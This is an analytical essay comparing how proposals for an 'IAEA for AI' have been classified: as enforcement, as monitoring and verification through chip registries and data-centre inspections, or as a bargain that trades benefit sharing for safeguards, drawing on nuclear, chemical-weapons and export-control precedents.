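"Enforcement" is an odd word for what the IAEA does, if it is meant in the narrow sense of imposing penalties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, concludes that the agency "does not have the authority to take action directly", which is correct for sanctions and the use of force.

Maas and Villalobos can fairly reply that they define Model 4 by its purpose, not by the power to punish. Safeguards help keep nuclear material out of weapons, partly because a government that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat. Everyday usage also supports them, since most people would say a food inspector who reports a filthy kitchen works in enforcement, even if a court imposes the fine.

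This reply is weak because the purpose of Model 4 does not clearly separate it from Model 3. Model 3 includes Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization, under which states would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions; a global body proposed by Chowdhury that could order companies to change a generative AI model or stop its use; and Nemitz's suggested international court to enforce an AI treaty. All three have clearer means of enforcement than the IAEA, and all three could prevent the irresponsible deployment of AI, which is supposed to be the purpose of Model 4. Maas and Villalobos themselves write that some institutions in Model 3 take on "monitoring and enforcing norm compliance". In practice, the choice between the models seems to depend on whether a proposal's author emphasized common rules or the prevention of a particular danger.

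Some writers apply the word "enforcement" to a whole system of treaties and institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on controlling the computing power behind advanced AI, describes the NPT as the source of the commitments, the IAEA as the body that verifies them, and the two together as a system in which rules are "agreed upon, enforced, and verified". This is more accurate than calling the agency alone an enforcer, though it still leaves out the Security Council and the governments that apply sanctions. An "IAEA for AI" could be part of such a system only if the treaty, the Security Council and those governments also had equivalents for AI.

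The two uses of the word also explain why sources seem to disagree about how much people have discussed enforcement. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos described proposals under Model 4 as "particularly widespread and prevalent". In February 2025, *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described the conversation about enforcing an AI treaty as "only just emerging". Maas and Villalobos were counting inspections, licenses and registers, which many people had proposed. The post was about how to make such a treaty effective, and it drew on the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. Maas and Villalobos left that court and other international tribunals out of their seven models because people rarely proposed them for AI.

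The label affects how the review presents criticism. Under Model 4, Maas and Villalobos report that Kaushik and Korda oppose what they see as hopes for a "wholesale ban" on dangerous AI. That objection is reasonable against a ban but much weaker against an agency modeled on the IAEA, which promotes nuclear technology. Maas and Villalobos seem aware of the problem, since they write that critics have concentrated on the nuclear analogy "whether fairly or not".

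### How a later citation narrowed the classification

Someone who knows the review only through another paper may see the label without the qualifications. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may drive their use into places with less oversight. It recommends building safeguards into AI chips, under a multilateral body with a role similar to the IAEA's. To support this, Gomes reports that Maas and Villalobos cataloged seven institutional models, including enforcement, policy coordination and scientific consensus-building, and adds that the IAEA is "one of the most recurrent examples in the enforcement model".

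Gomes's summary is correct but incomplete. It omits the IAEA's place in policy coordination, even though it names that model in the same sentence. It also leaves out emergency response and the distribution of benefits, and therefore the notification convention and the fuel bank. It doesn't include Maas and Villalobos's remark that they mainly had the agency's Department of Safeguards in mind. A reader could easily conclude that they regard the IAEA only as an enforcement body.

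The omission also left Gomes without some useful support. Much of *The Open-Weight Paradox* is about countries, mainly in the Global South, that lack the computing power to train advanced AI and need access to other people's models. Model 7 covers access on agreed conditions, with the fuel bank as its example. Gomes instead relies on a study of the NPT by Klein and Patrick for the idea of conditional access.

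Gomes places the IAEA under enforcement but correctly explains, a few paragraphs later, that the strongest enforcement happens elsewhere. The body proposed in the paper would respond to violations by first requiring the offender to fix the problem, then suspending certification, and finally referring serious cases to a separate enforcement body. Gomes compares this last step to the IAEA Board's reports to the Security Council and General Assembly, and points out that export controls belong to states, not the agency.

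A single paper cannot show how common this kind of narrowing is, and other authors have used the review without narrowing it this way. Hatz cites it only for the point that the IAEA is a frequent model for AI institutions, and lists the agency's difficulties with enforcement among the usual criticisms of the idea. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online tracker from a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, draws on the review but replaces its seven models with "building blocks", which include safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing and compliance mechanisms. One institution can have several building blocks, so someone classifying the IAEA under this scheme could count both its inspectors and its fuel bank.

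## Classified as a monitoring and verification regime

On a narrower reading than "enforcement", an "IAEA for AI" checks whether states are keeping the AI rules they have agreed on, and governments decide how to respond to violations. Nuclear safeguards work this way under the NPT, so the "monitoring and verification" label fits the best-known part of the IAEA quite well. Such an agency would depend on governments to agree on rules precise enough to check and to act when it reports violations.

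### Five security agreements compared

*Governing dual-use technologies*, by Akash Wasil and five co-authors, looks for lessons in five earlier agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. For each agreement, it describes the purpose, powers and governance, and a case in which a member appeared to break the rules.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What can follow a violation | Case of non-compliance |
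|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The agency's inspectors | A report to the UN Security Council | Iran's undeclared nuclear program |
| START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia, through mutual inspections and satellites | Talks in a joint commission | Russia blocked inspections and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The organization's inspectors | Loss of membership rights, recommended sanctions or referral to the Security Council | Syria lost its rights in 2021, but Russia's vetoes prevented stronger action |
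| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and technology exports | Nobody; members exchange information | No formal procedure, and no way to expel a member | Russia obstructed updates to the export lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody; members report on themselves | Consultation between states | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program |

Wasil and co-authors conclude that verification is essential and that penalties often depend on someone outside the inspecting body, as they do for the IAEA. Their best evidence that verification matters is the biological weapons treaty. The Soviet program employed more than 50,000 people, and it came to light only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

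Five cases can't show how much difference the inspectors made, since states may accept inspection mostly when they already intend to comply. Inspectors can also miss a great deal, as they did with Iraq's secret program before 1991.

States can verify an agreement without an agency. Under the START treaties, two governments inspected each other's bases and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Wasil and co-authors suggest that the United States and China could borrow from this model for a bilateral AI agreement. An international inspectorate becomes more useful when there are too many parties for each to inspect all the others, or when smaller states can't afford inspectors of their own.

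If verification is the main aim, the OPCW may be a better model than the IAEA. A member can demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no state had requested one when the paper appeared, which suggests that governments are wary of even asking for such an intrusive inspection.

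Later that year, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) described such proposals more broadly. They "generally" refer to an institution that would ensure safe AI development, set and monitor safety standards, and spread the benefits of AI around the world. Only "some" would have it monitor advanced chips and verify that their owners use them safely. Wasil does not say how many proposals this summary covers, but by this account verification is only one of the institution's usual functions, alongside sharing benefits.

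Wasil's own interest is closer to pure verification. The article considers a plan in which states ban research on artificial general intelligence everywhere except at one joint international laboratory. The agreement between states would impose the ban, and inspectors would only look for secret projects and report whether anyone was breaking it.

### What inspectors would check

Nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, because the largest models need thousands of specialized chips. Two papers from 2023 did much to start this line of research. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements need not be harder than problems nuclear arms control had already managed. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed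 a way to verify rules on large training runs by monitoring chips.

Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 calculations without notifying a regulator, a threshold Belfield describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the time, can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 calculations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A company could finish in 100 days with 29,000 chips, or in 290 days with 10,000. Inspectors who know how many chips are unaccounted for can estimate the largest model someone might have trained in secret, although the estimate rises as chips get faster.

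Belfield would first establish where advanced chips are by giving each one a unique identity and recording its movements in a registry, from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin. Auditors could then visit suppliers and data centers to look for a random sample of the registered chips. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Sampling cannot find unregistered chips, so tracking has to start at the factory.

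Remote checks could reduce visits. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is within a certain distance. Belfield writes that a chip smuggled to China would answer a few microseconds later than one in Europe. The difference would actually be tens of milliseconds, which makes the method easier to use than Belfield's figure suggests. Ordinary network delays would still make the distance estimate less precise.

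Belfield proposes that data center operators report large facilities and give auditors anonymized accounts of how customers use them. Inspectors could later visit the biggest sites and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the monitoring features. They would compare their findings with the operator's reports, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's contents with its accounts. A site large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

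An inspector who knows that a data center has 30,000 busy chips still doesn't know what they are computing. Shavit proposed that software on each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors could later repeat parts of the run to check that the record produced the model whose fingerprints were on the chips. They could then confirm how a company had trained a model without the chips themselves revealing the model to outsiders.

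Belfield also describes a simpler check, which the paper credits to Shavit. An auditor sends puzzles to random chips, and a chip that is busy with other work fails to answer in time. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so a late answer might mean that the chip is running secret training or that it is serving a company's ordinary customers.

These methods can establish that a company declared its training run and used the amount of computing power it reported, but they can't show that the finished model is safe, so someone still has to test it. The threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be much less attractive if such improvements, or training spread across many small sites, made large clusters less important.

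In July 2025, Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A state that defeated one method might still be caught by another. But they warned that many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. An agency set up then could have begun with a chip registry and site visits, but checks on the content of training runs would have had to wait.

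### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield's plan dates from September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025. It divides the work between the International AI Agency, or "IAEA for AI", and the Secure Chips Agreement, or "NPT for AI".

| | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Develops common standards for safe and secure AI | Commits members to apply the agency's standards and track advanced chips |
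| Checks | Monitors compliance and may eventually inspect data centers | Relies on the agency's findings, with a registry and audits for chips |
| Consequences | None specified | Members refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to states not found compliant |
| Benefits | Promotes research and access to AI | Lets compliant states buy advanced chips |

In this plan, the agency checks compliance and other governments penalize violations, as the monitoring and verification label implies. But the agency would also write most of the rules it checked, whereas under the NPT the IAEA verifies a promise that states made in the treaty itself. Belfield borrows a different part of the NPT, Article III's condition that parties may export nuclear material and certain equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. The "NPT for AI" would therefore mainly pressure states to follow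 the agency's rules.

Belfield uses the word "safeguards" for these rules, which cover areas such as risk assessments, model testing and protection against theft. The paper compares agreed testing methods to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". At the IAEA, however, safeguards and safety standards are separate. Belfield's inspectors would combine the two by checking compliance with safety standards, and violators could lose their supply of chips.

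Inspection would also come last. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They would first test separately, then share methods, and then agree on standards at international summits. Monitoring would start very mildly, perhaps by checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Visits to data centers are the fifth and final stage, so for years this "IAEA for AI" would have no inspectors in the usual sense. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not have its model agreement for NPT inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

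Membership is a more serious difficulty. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of rivalry, disputes over export controls and fears of espionage. A small group could run the chip agreement, since companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. But countries need verification most when they distrust each other, and an agency without China could not reassure Americans about Chinese laboratories or the Chinese about American ones.

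Belfield argues that the agreement would be fairer to China than the existing export controls, because a state that proved its compliance could regain access to chips. That offer means little unless China can join the agency or have another body certify its compliance. The plan's two parts therefore favor different memberships, since an alliance is the easiest way to control chips but a broad membership would make the inspections more valuable.

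### Certifying jurisdictions

Belfield considers the International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues the "most similar substantive proposal", even though that organization is modeled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Belfield doesn't argue the point at length, but both plans have an international body that develops common standards and monitors compliance, and both leave the penalties to trading partners. The word "substantive" excludes the 2023 calls for an "IAEA for AI", which Belfield thought had too little content to compare with anything.

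Before it could certify a jurisdiction, the organization would develop standards with national regulators and companies. A state that wanted a certificate would write the standards into its law and set up a regulator. The organization would then assess whether the law met the standards and whether the regulator could enforce it. The authors expect the organization to look at results as well as legislation, as the anti-money-laundering body FATF does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes.

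The proposal also outlines what a national law might contain. Companies would need a license to develop or deploy a model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 calculations. Firms that did large-scale training would themselves need a license, as would data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms and would have to account for the chips they bought. The national regulator, not the international organization, would check compliance.

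If a company trained a large model without telling anyone, IAEA-style inspectors would look for the model, or traces of it, at the data center. The International AI Organization would instead check whether the country's regulator had the powers, staff and information to find it. Leaving the search to the regulator protects trade secrets and lets the regulator respond quickly, without waiting for an international board.

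The arrangement works less well if the government is the suspect. Even a competent regulator may ignore a project its own government wants to hide. IAEA safeguards exist mainly for that situation, because the usual worry is that a state is deceiving the agency, as in Iran. Trager and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which they consider harder to regulate. That makes their plan more realistic but less useful to anyone who wants an "IAEA for AI" to verify an arms control treaty.

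One objection to the IAEA model is that its NPT inspections verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers accept some safeguards voluntarily, but the system does not depend on inspecting them. The leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to start with the kind of states that the NPT largely exempts. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would accept a close copy, although great powers have sometimes agreed to mutual inspections, as they did under START.

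Belfield describes the difference between monitoring jurisdictions and monitoring projects as a spectrum, and the details of the Trager plan support this. A government without the money or expertise for its own regulator could ask the proposed organization to monitor its companies directly. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that people would trust an elevator less if its owner had inspected it. The organization might also track advanced chips, a task that Trager and colleagues compare to the IAEA's tracking of nuclear material.

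The other difference Belfield mentions is that the NPT backs the IAEA, while the aviation, shipping and financial bodies have no such non-proliferation regime. That is true of the precedents but only partly true of the proposal, whose option of denying chips to uncertified jurisdictions closely resembles the Secure Chips Agreement. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a commitment to ban such exports could itself be a certification standard.

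Evidence from other fields gives certification some support, but less than Trager and colleagues suggest. They report that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of the decline. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. This increase shows that a body without inspectors or a treaty can get governments to change their rules, but it doesn't measure how much money laundering the new rules prevented.

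### The UN advisory body's ranking of functions

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose terms of reference included the functions, form and timing of a possible international AI agency. The UN (2023) published the body's interim report on 21 December 2023. Its central proposal was a list of seven functions, including scanning the horizon for risks and helping countries to share data, computing capacity and talent. The functions are ordered roughly from light to demanding. Scientific assessment is first, monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses are sixth, and compliance and accountability are last, so the report lists monitoring and compliance as separate functions.

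On 19 September 2024, the UN released its advisers' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN, 2024). The advisers recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training, a fund, a framework for data and a small UN office to support them. They did not recommend an agency. They wrote that the case for one with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not been made and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization.

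That phrase groups monitoring, verification and enforcement together, to be considered only if the risks of AI become more serious and more concentrated. The executive summary also lists them among "harder functions" that might need more authority and money. Deferring all three makes sense if they all require governments to give up some control, but grouping them could lead readers to reject verification because they oppose international enforcement. A state might well let inspectors check its data centers but not punish anyone, as most states do with nuclear inspectors.

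The advisers again separate the functions that a future agency could perform: setting safety standards, monitoring dangerous systems, investigating incidents, verifying compliance with international obligations, coordinating accountability and emergency responses, and promoting peaceful uses. They don't list enforcement, although "accountability" could cover some of it. The IAEA is one of six precedents they name for these functions, along with the OPCW, ICAO, the shipping organization IMO, the physics laboratory CERN and the Biological Weapons Convention.

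The IAEA also appears in two of the four lessons that the UN report draws from older institutions. In one, it and the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the world's financial system, are examples of monitoring severe risks. In the other, it and CERN are examples of giving countries access to technology. The advisers recommend deciding which functions AI needs before choosing an institution to copy, and they follow their own advice by dividing the IAEA between the two lessons. They also say the nuclear analogy has "clear" limits, since AI has much wider uses and would be cheaper to weaponize and easier to hide.

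In the lesson on monitoring, the advisers attribute the IAEA's influence to inspections combined with "the threat of Security Council action". They treat that threat as part of the IAEA's approach, although it comes from another body. Their list of functions for a future AI agency includes no equivalent threat, so governments would have to decide separately who would act on the agency's findings.

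## Classified as an agency for promotion and safeguards

The UN's advisers used the IAEA as an example of monitoring in one lesson and of sharing technology in another. The IAEA links the two, because states receive help with nuclear energy and accept inspectors in return. Some writers see this exchange as the main reason to copy the agency. Their "IAEA for AI" would offer countries AI they could not easily get elsewhere if they limited how they used it and let someone check.

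### The terms of the exchange

Under Article IV of the NPT, member states promise "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful nuclear energy. States without nuclear weapons promise in return not to acquire them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how leading countries could share access to finished AI systems, some of the money AI earns, and the resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data. Countries might receive these benefits only if they joined agreements on AI safety.

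| | Nuclear energy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the holders give | Equipment, fuel, training and advice | Computing power, access to models, training or money |
| What recipients accept | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards on their nuclear material | Safety rules, limits on building their own advanced models, and inspection |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | An international agency, national regulators or the company hosting the system |
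| If a recipient defaults | It may lose assistance, and the IAEA may report it to the Security Council | It loses access to models or chips |
| If a holder defaults | The recipient can complain, buy elsewhere or leave the treaty | The recipient can find another supplier or start its own program |

Recipients have good reason to worry about the last row. The IAEA can cut off help to a state that cheats, but it can do little about a supplier that loses interest. Dennis and colleagues point out that only a few rich countries have ever met the UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, and they expect similar skepticism about promises to share AI.

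In 2024 Law and Ho asked whether a dual mandate could be a model for governing AI. According to Hatz, they draw on the politics of "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the UN in December 1953. The United States had a large lead in nuclear technology, and Eisenhower offered to promote its peaceful uses while limiting its dangers. The parallel favors a dual mandate, since a country that leads in AI could make a similar offer. Hatz also cites Law and Ho for two objections to the idea. Software, which spreads and changes much faster than nuclear material, is difficult to monitor, and copying any single institution would be a mistake.

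The first objection is about safeguards, but it also weakens the promotional half. If nobody can tell whether a recipient is keeping its promises, the recipient can break them and still receive the benefits.

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos also describe a timing problem, which they credit to Law and Sepasspour. The IAEA took forty years to acquire its present inspection powers. An AI agency that developed at this pace might spend decades distributing a technology before it could properly check how countries used it.

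### When sharing could stop a race

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, used a mathematical model to work out when an exchange of this kind could prevent a race for powerful AI. The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and in each round both decide whether to fund research. Research may produce an immediately useful discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that advances the frontier might also be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner benefits in every later round, while the loser is left worse off. Neither state knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take, but in the basic version each can see what the other is doing.

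Under the deal, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. Shared technology carries no accident risk because the leader has already tested it. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends permanently and both states go back to acting in their own interest, which usually means racing. The leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research.

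In Stafford and Trager's "Hopeless Laggard effect", a laggard that is far enough behind stops doing research, sometimes in exchange for technology and sometimes even though the leader offers nothing. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, even a distant laggard will keep doing research, and the leader may see little reason to offer it a deal. In that case, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

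One of their examples, which uses illustrative numbers, shows how narrow the range can be. Research costs 1 per round and produces a discovery 40 percent of the time. A discovery is worth 0.9 per round to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each state that does research causes expected accident losses of 0.25 to itself and 0.25 to the other. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4.

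| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop research | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would stop research | Prefers not to share | Race |

Staying out saves the laggard 1.25 per round, the sum of its research cost and the harm it would suffer from its own accidents. It also receives discoveries about as fast as it would have made them. But if it is only one discovery behind, it has a good chance of winning, and winning is worth 5 more per round than losing.

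The leader, by contrast, loses 0.45 per round by sharing a discovery and saves only 0.25 in accident losses by keeping the laggard out of research. It therefore shares only if it is also afraid enough of losing the race, and at a gap of three it isn't. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, no gap would produce a deal. The laggard would settle for the leader's technology even when close behind, but the leader would not fear losing enough to share it.

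In this example, a bigger lead ruins the deal, but *International AI Institutions* mentions only the Hopeless Laggard effect, which suggests that a bigger lead always helps.

Sharing can fail for other reasons too. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the states race no matter how far apart they are. If the laggard can do research in secret, some deals collapse, although others survive because the breakthrough is far off or accidents are very harmful. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two states can agree on a fixed schedule for sharing. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

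Paying the laggard in cash works in some cases where sharing technology does not. But the gap grows while the laggard stands still, and eventually the leader may have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

Despite the paper's title, its model contains no agency or inspectors. Stafford and Trager introduce an institution like the IAEA only in their conclusion. It would arrange the exchange, share knowledge and help organize sanctions. They accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, but their "IAEA" is still mainly a broker. It would also leave the leader free to pursue transformative AI, so it would do little for anyone who thinks nobody should build it yet. Stafford and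 Trager acknowledge that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

### Which parts of Chips for Peace resemble the IAEA

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes the exchange as a policy for the United States and its allies. Members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement. O'Keefe expects each commitment to support the others. For example, shared benefits would compensate states for the burden of regulation, and chip controls would keep nonmembers from building dangerous systems under looser rules.

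The regulatory part resembles the IAEA in several ways. A central organization would issue standards that members would write into their own laws. Its experts could inspect members or evaluate their compliance. Members would also review one another, a practice that O'Keefe attributes to both the IAEA and FATF, the anti-money-laundering body. Powerful members would add their own intelligence and diplomatic pressure. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the most advanced hardware and software.

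Benefit sharing also has a precedent in the IAEA, but O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think the agency's programs fell short of their aims. Recipients would therefore help design the new programs. They might choose cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

The restrictions on outsiders come from a different tradition. O'Keefe writes that Chips for Peace could at first look much like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries. The controls could cover chips, chipmaking equipment, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of risky models. Most states could join if they accepted the rules, an option COCOM's targets did not have, although O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

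Export controls also already exist. Belfield dates the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips to the American controls of October 2022. Governments would still have to create and pay for ambitious benefit sharing. If they never did, the result would be a more appealingly named version of COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War.

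Chip controls could also make states keener to join the bargain but less able to protest if the benefits stopped. Stafford and Trager note that limiting the spread of a technology makes an offer to share it more valuable. But in their model, the leader keeps its promise because the laggard could start racing again, and a state without advanced chips cannot make that threat. O'Keefe would oblige the countries that gain most from AI to contribute, but expulsion is a weak threat to the countries that control the chip supply.

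Recipients could default too. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received. If the state instead gets access to a model running on someone else's computers, the provider can switch it off, which avoids this problem but makes the recipient dependent on the provider.

### Whether promotion undermines control

An agency that promotes a technology may be reluctant to find fault with it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency, after critics complained that the commission was too easy on the industry it promoted.

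The conflict between promotion and safeguards is milder at the IAEA, whose safeguards inspectors look for nuclear material that is missing or undeclared. They do not have to decide whether nuclear power is a good idea or whether a reactor is safe. The conflict could be worse at an AI agency, because a model might be dangerous in the same civilian uses that the agency promoted. Its inspectors might then have to condemn a model their colleagues had just delivered. Separate departments would help, but the agency's reputation would still depend on both.

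Spreading dangerous capability is probably the more serious risk. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a "robust debate" over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. One of these, by Brown and Kaplow, looked at the IAEA's own technical cooperation.

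But Fuhrmann, whose work is among those studies, also found that states that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons program. Gibbons found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join non-proliferation agreements, after India's 1974 nuclear test led most major suppliers to make membership a condition of their help.

Governments that want a bomb have good reason to ask for civilian assistance, so these correlations may exaggerate the harm that assistance does. Conditions on assistance probably matter a great deal, and work best when all the main suppliers insist on them. But the IAEA's assistance already came with conditions, so Brown and Kaplow's result suggests that conditions may not be enough.

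The danger of sharing AI depends heavily on what is shared. Dennis and colleagues worry that wider access to advanced systems could help people make weapons, and that more competitors could increase the pressure to skimp on safety testing. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosted access gives the provider more control, and cloud companies could check whether a customer was using shared computing power to train a risky model. Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure and narrow applications, such as those for health care or farming, safer places to start. Sharing these is worthwhile, but an offer of a crop-disease app, for example, might not persuade a government to open its data centers to inspectors.

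Safer forms of sharing also give the provider more power. A country that ran its public services on a foreign model would struggle to refuse new demands from its supplier. Dennis and colleagues add that a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions as a "benefit". An international agency could act as a guarantor, for example by holding a reserve of computing capacity for members whose supplier had cut them off for political reasons, much as the IAEA's uranium reserve protects states that lose their commercial fuel supply.

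### Whether states would accept inspection without benefits

Defenders of the dual mandate can reply that an agency for control without promotion would have few members. The history of the NPT supports them. As Stafford and Trager recount, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty to stop the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between states with and without nuclear weapons. The objectors included several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 included the promises to share peaceful nuclear technology.

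Some historians doubt that this was a bargain. Swango argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and notes that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. But Swango also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join "unless they received something in exchange". This is strong evidence that benefits mattered to the states that had to accept inspection, whatever Washington intended. There were other inducements too, since the treaty also promised eventual nuclear disarmament and American allies had security guarantees.

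Several recent proposals on AI rely on the same reasoning. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is mainly about control, but its plan includes pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without the cost of fully independent programs. This pooling would begin before states accept verified limits.

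Other writers start with inequality and add safeguards. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that billions of people may miss out on AI's benefits. They combine redistribution and technology transfer with efforts to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) likewise recommends a roadmap that would manage risks and link governance to "equitable access". Dennis and colleagues had suggested that this dialogue, a new UN forum, could host talks on benefit sharing. All 193 UN member states took part in its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

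A proposal to share technology under controls doesn't have to invoke the IAEA. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms and data to help developing countries catch up. It cites the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property as its precedent.

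The exchange also doesn't need an international agency. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. It also recommended building secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under "safeguards" that would keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. This resembles Stafford and Trager's deal, in which the laggard receives technology but stays behind, except that here the United States would supply the technology and set the conditions.

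Rivals may not accept such terms. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who studied the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that other countries will find AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage just as unfair.

Benefits are also a weak incentive for the states that matter most. The United States and China develop their own advanced models and do not need an agency to provide them. The exchange is more likely to attract countries that couldn't build such systems soon anyway. Their membership would still help if it stopped companies from moving dangerous projects there. O'Keefe concedes that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China developed an independent chip industry and did not join.

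Even poorer countries may have alternatives. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that most of the world could already freely download models near the frontier, and O'Keefe expects competition from Chinese aid with fewer conditions. An agency can demand inspection in return for AI only if countries cannot get something almost as good without inspection.

### Why the exchange has no category of its own

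A framework that gives each function its own category has to split this exchange across categories. Under the seven models in *International AI Institutions*, O'Keefe's domestic regulation would fit policy coordination, the shared benefits would fit distribution, and the chip controls would fit enforcement. Maas and Villalobos put Stafford and Trager's proposal only under distribution, although the leader in that proposal shares technology to get the laggard to stop its research.

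Their distribution model comes closest, since it allows for conditional access. They describe it as a way to share goods that someone might misuse, so the conditions would naturally apply to those goods. The IAEA's Statute similarly makes safeguards a condition of the agency's help with a particular project. NPT safeguards also cover material that a state produced without help. An AI agency with terms like the NPT's could inspect a country's own data centers because the country had accepted access to someone else's model.

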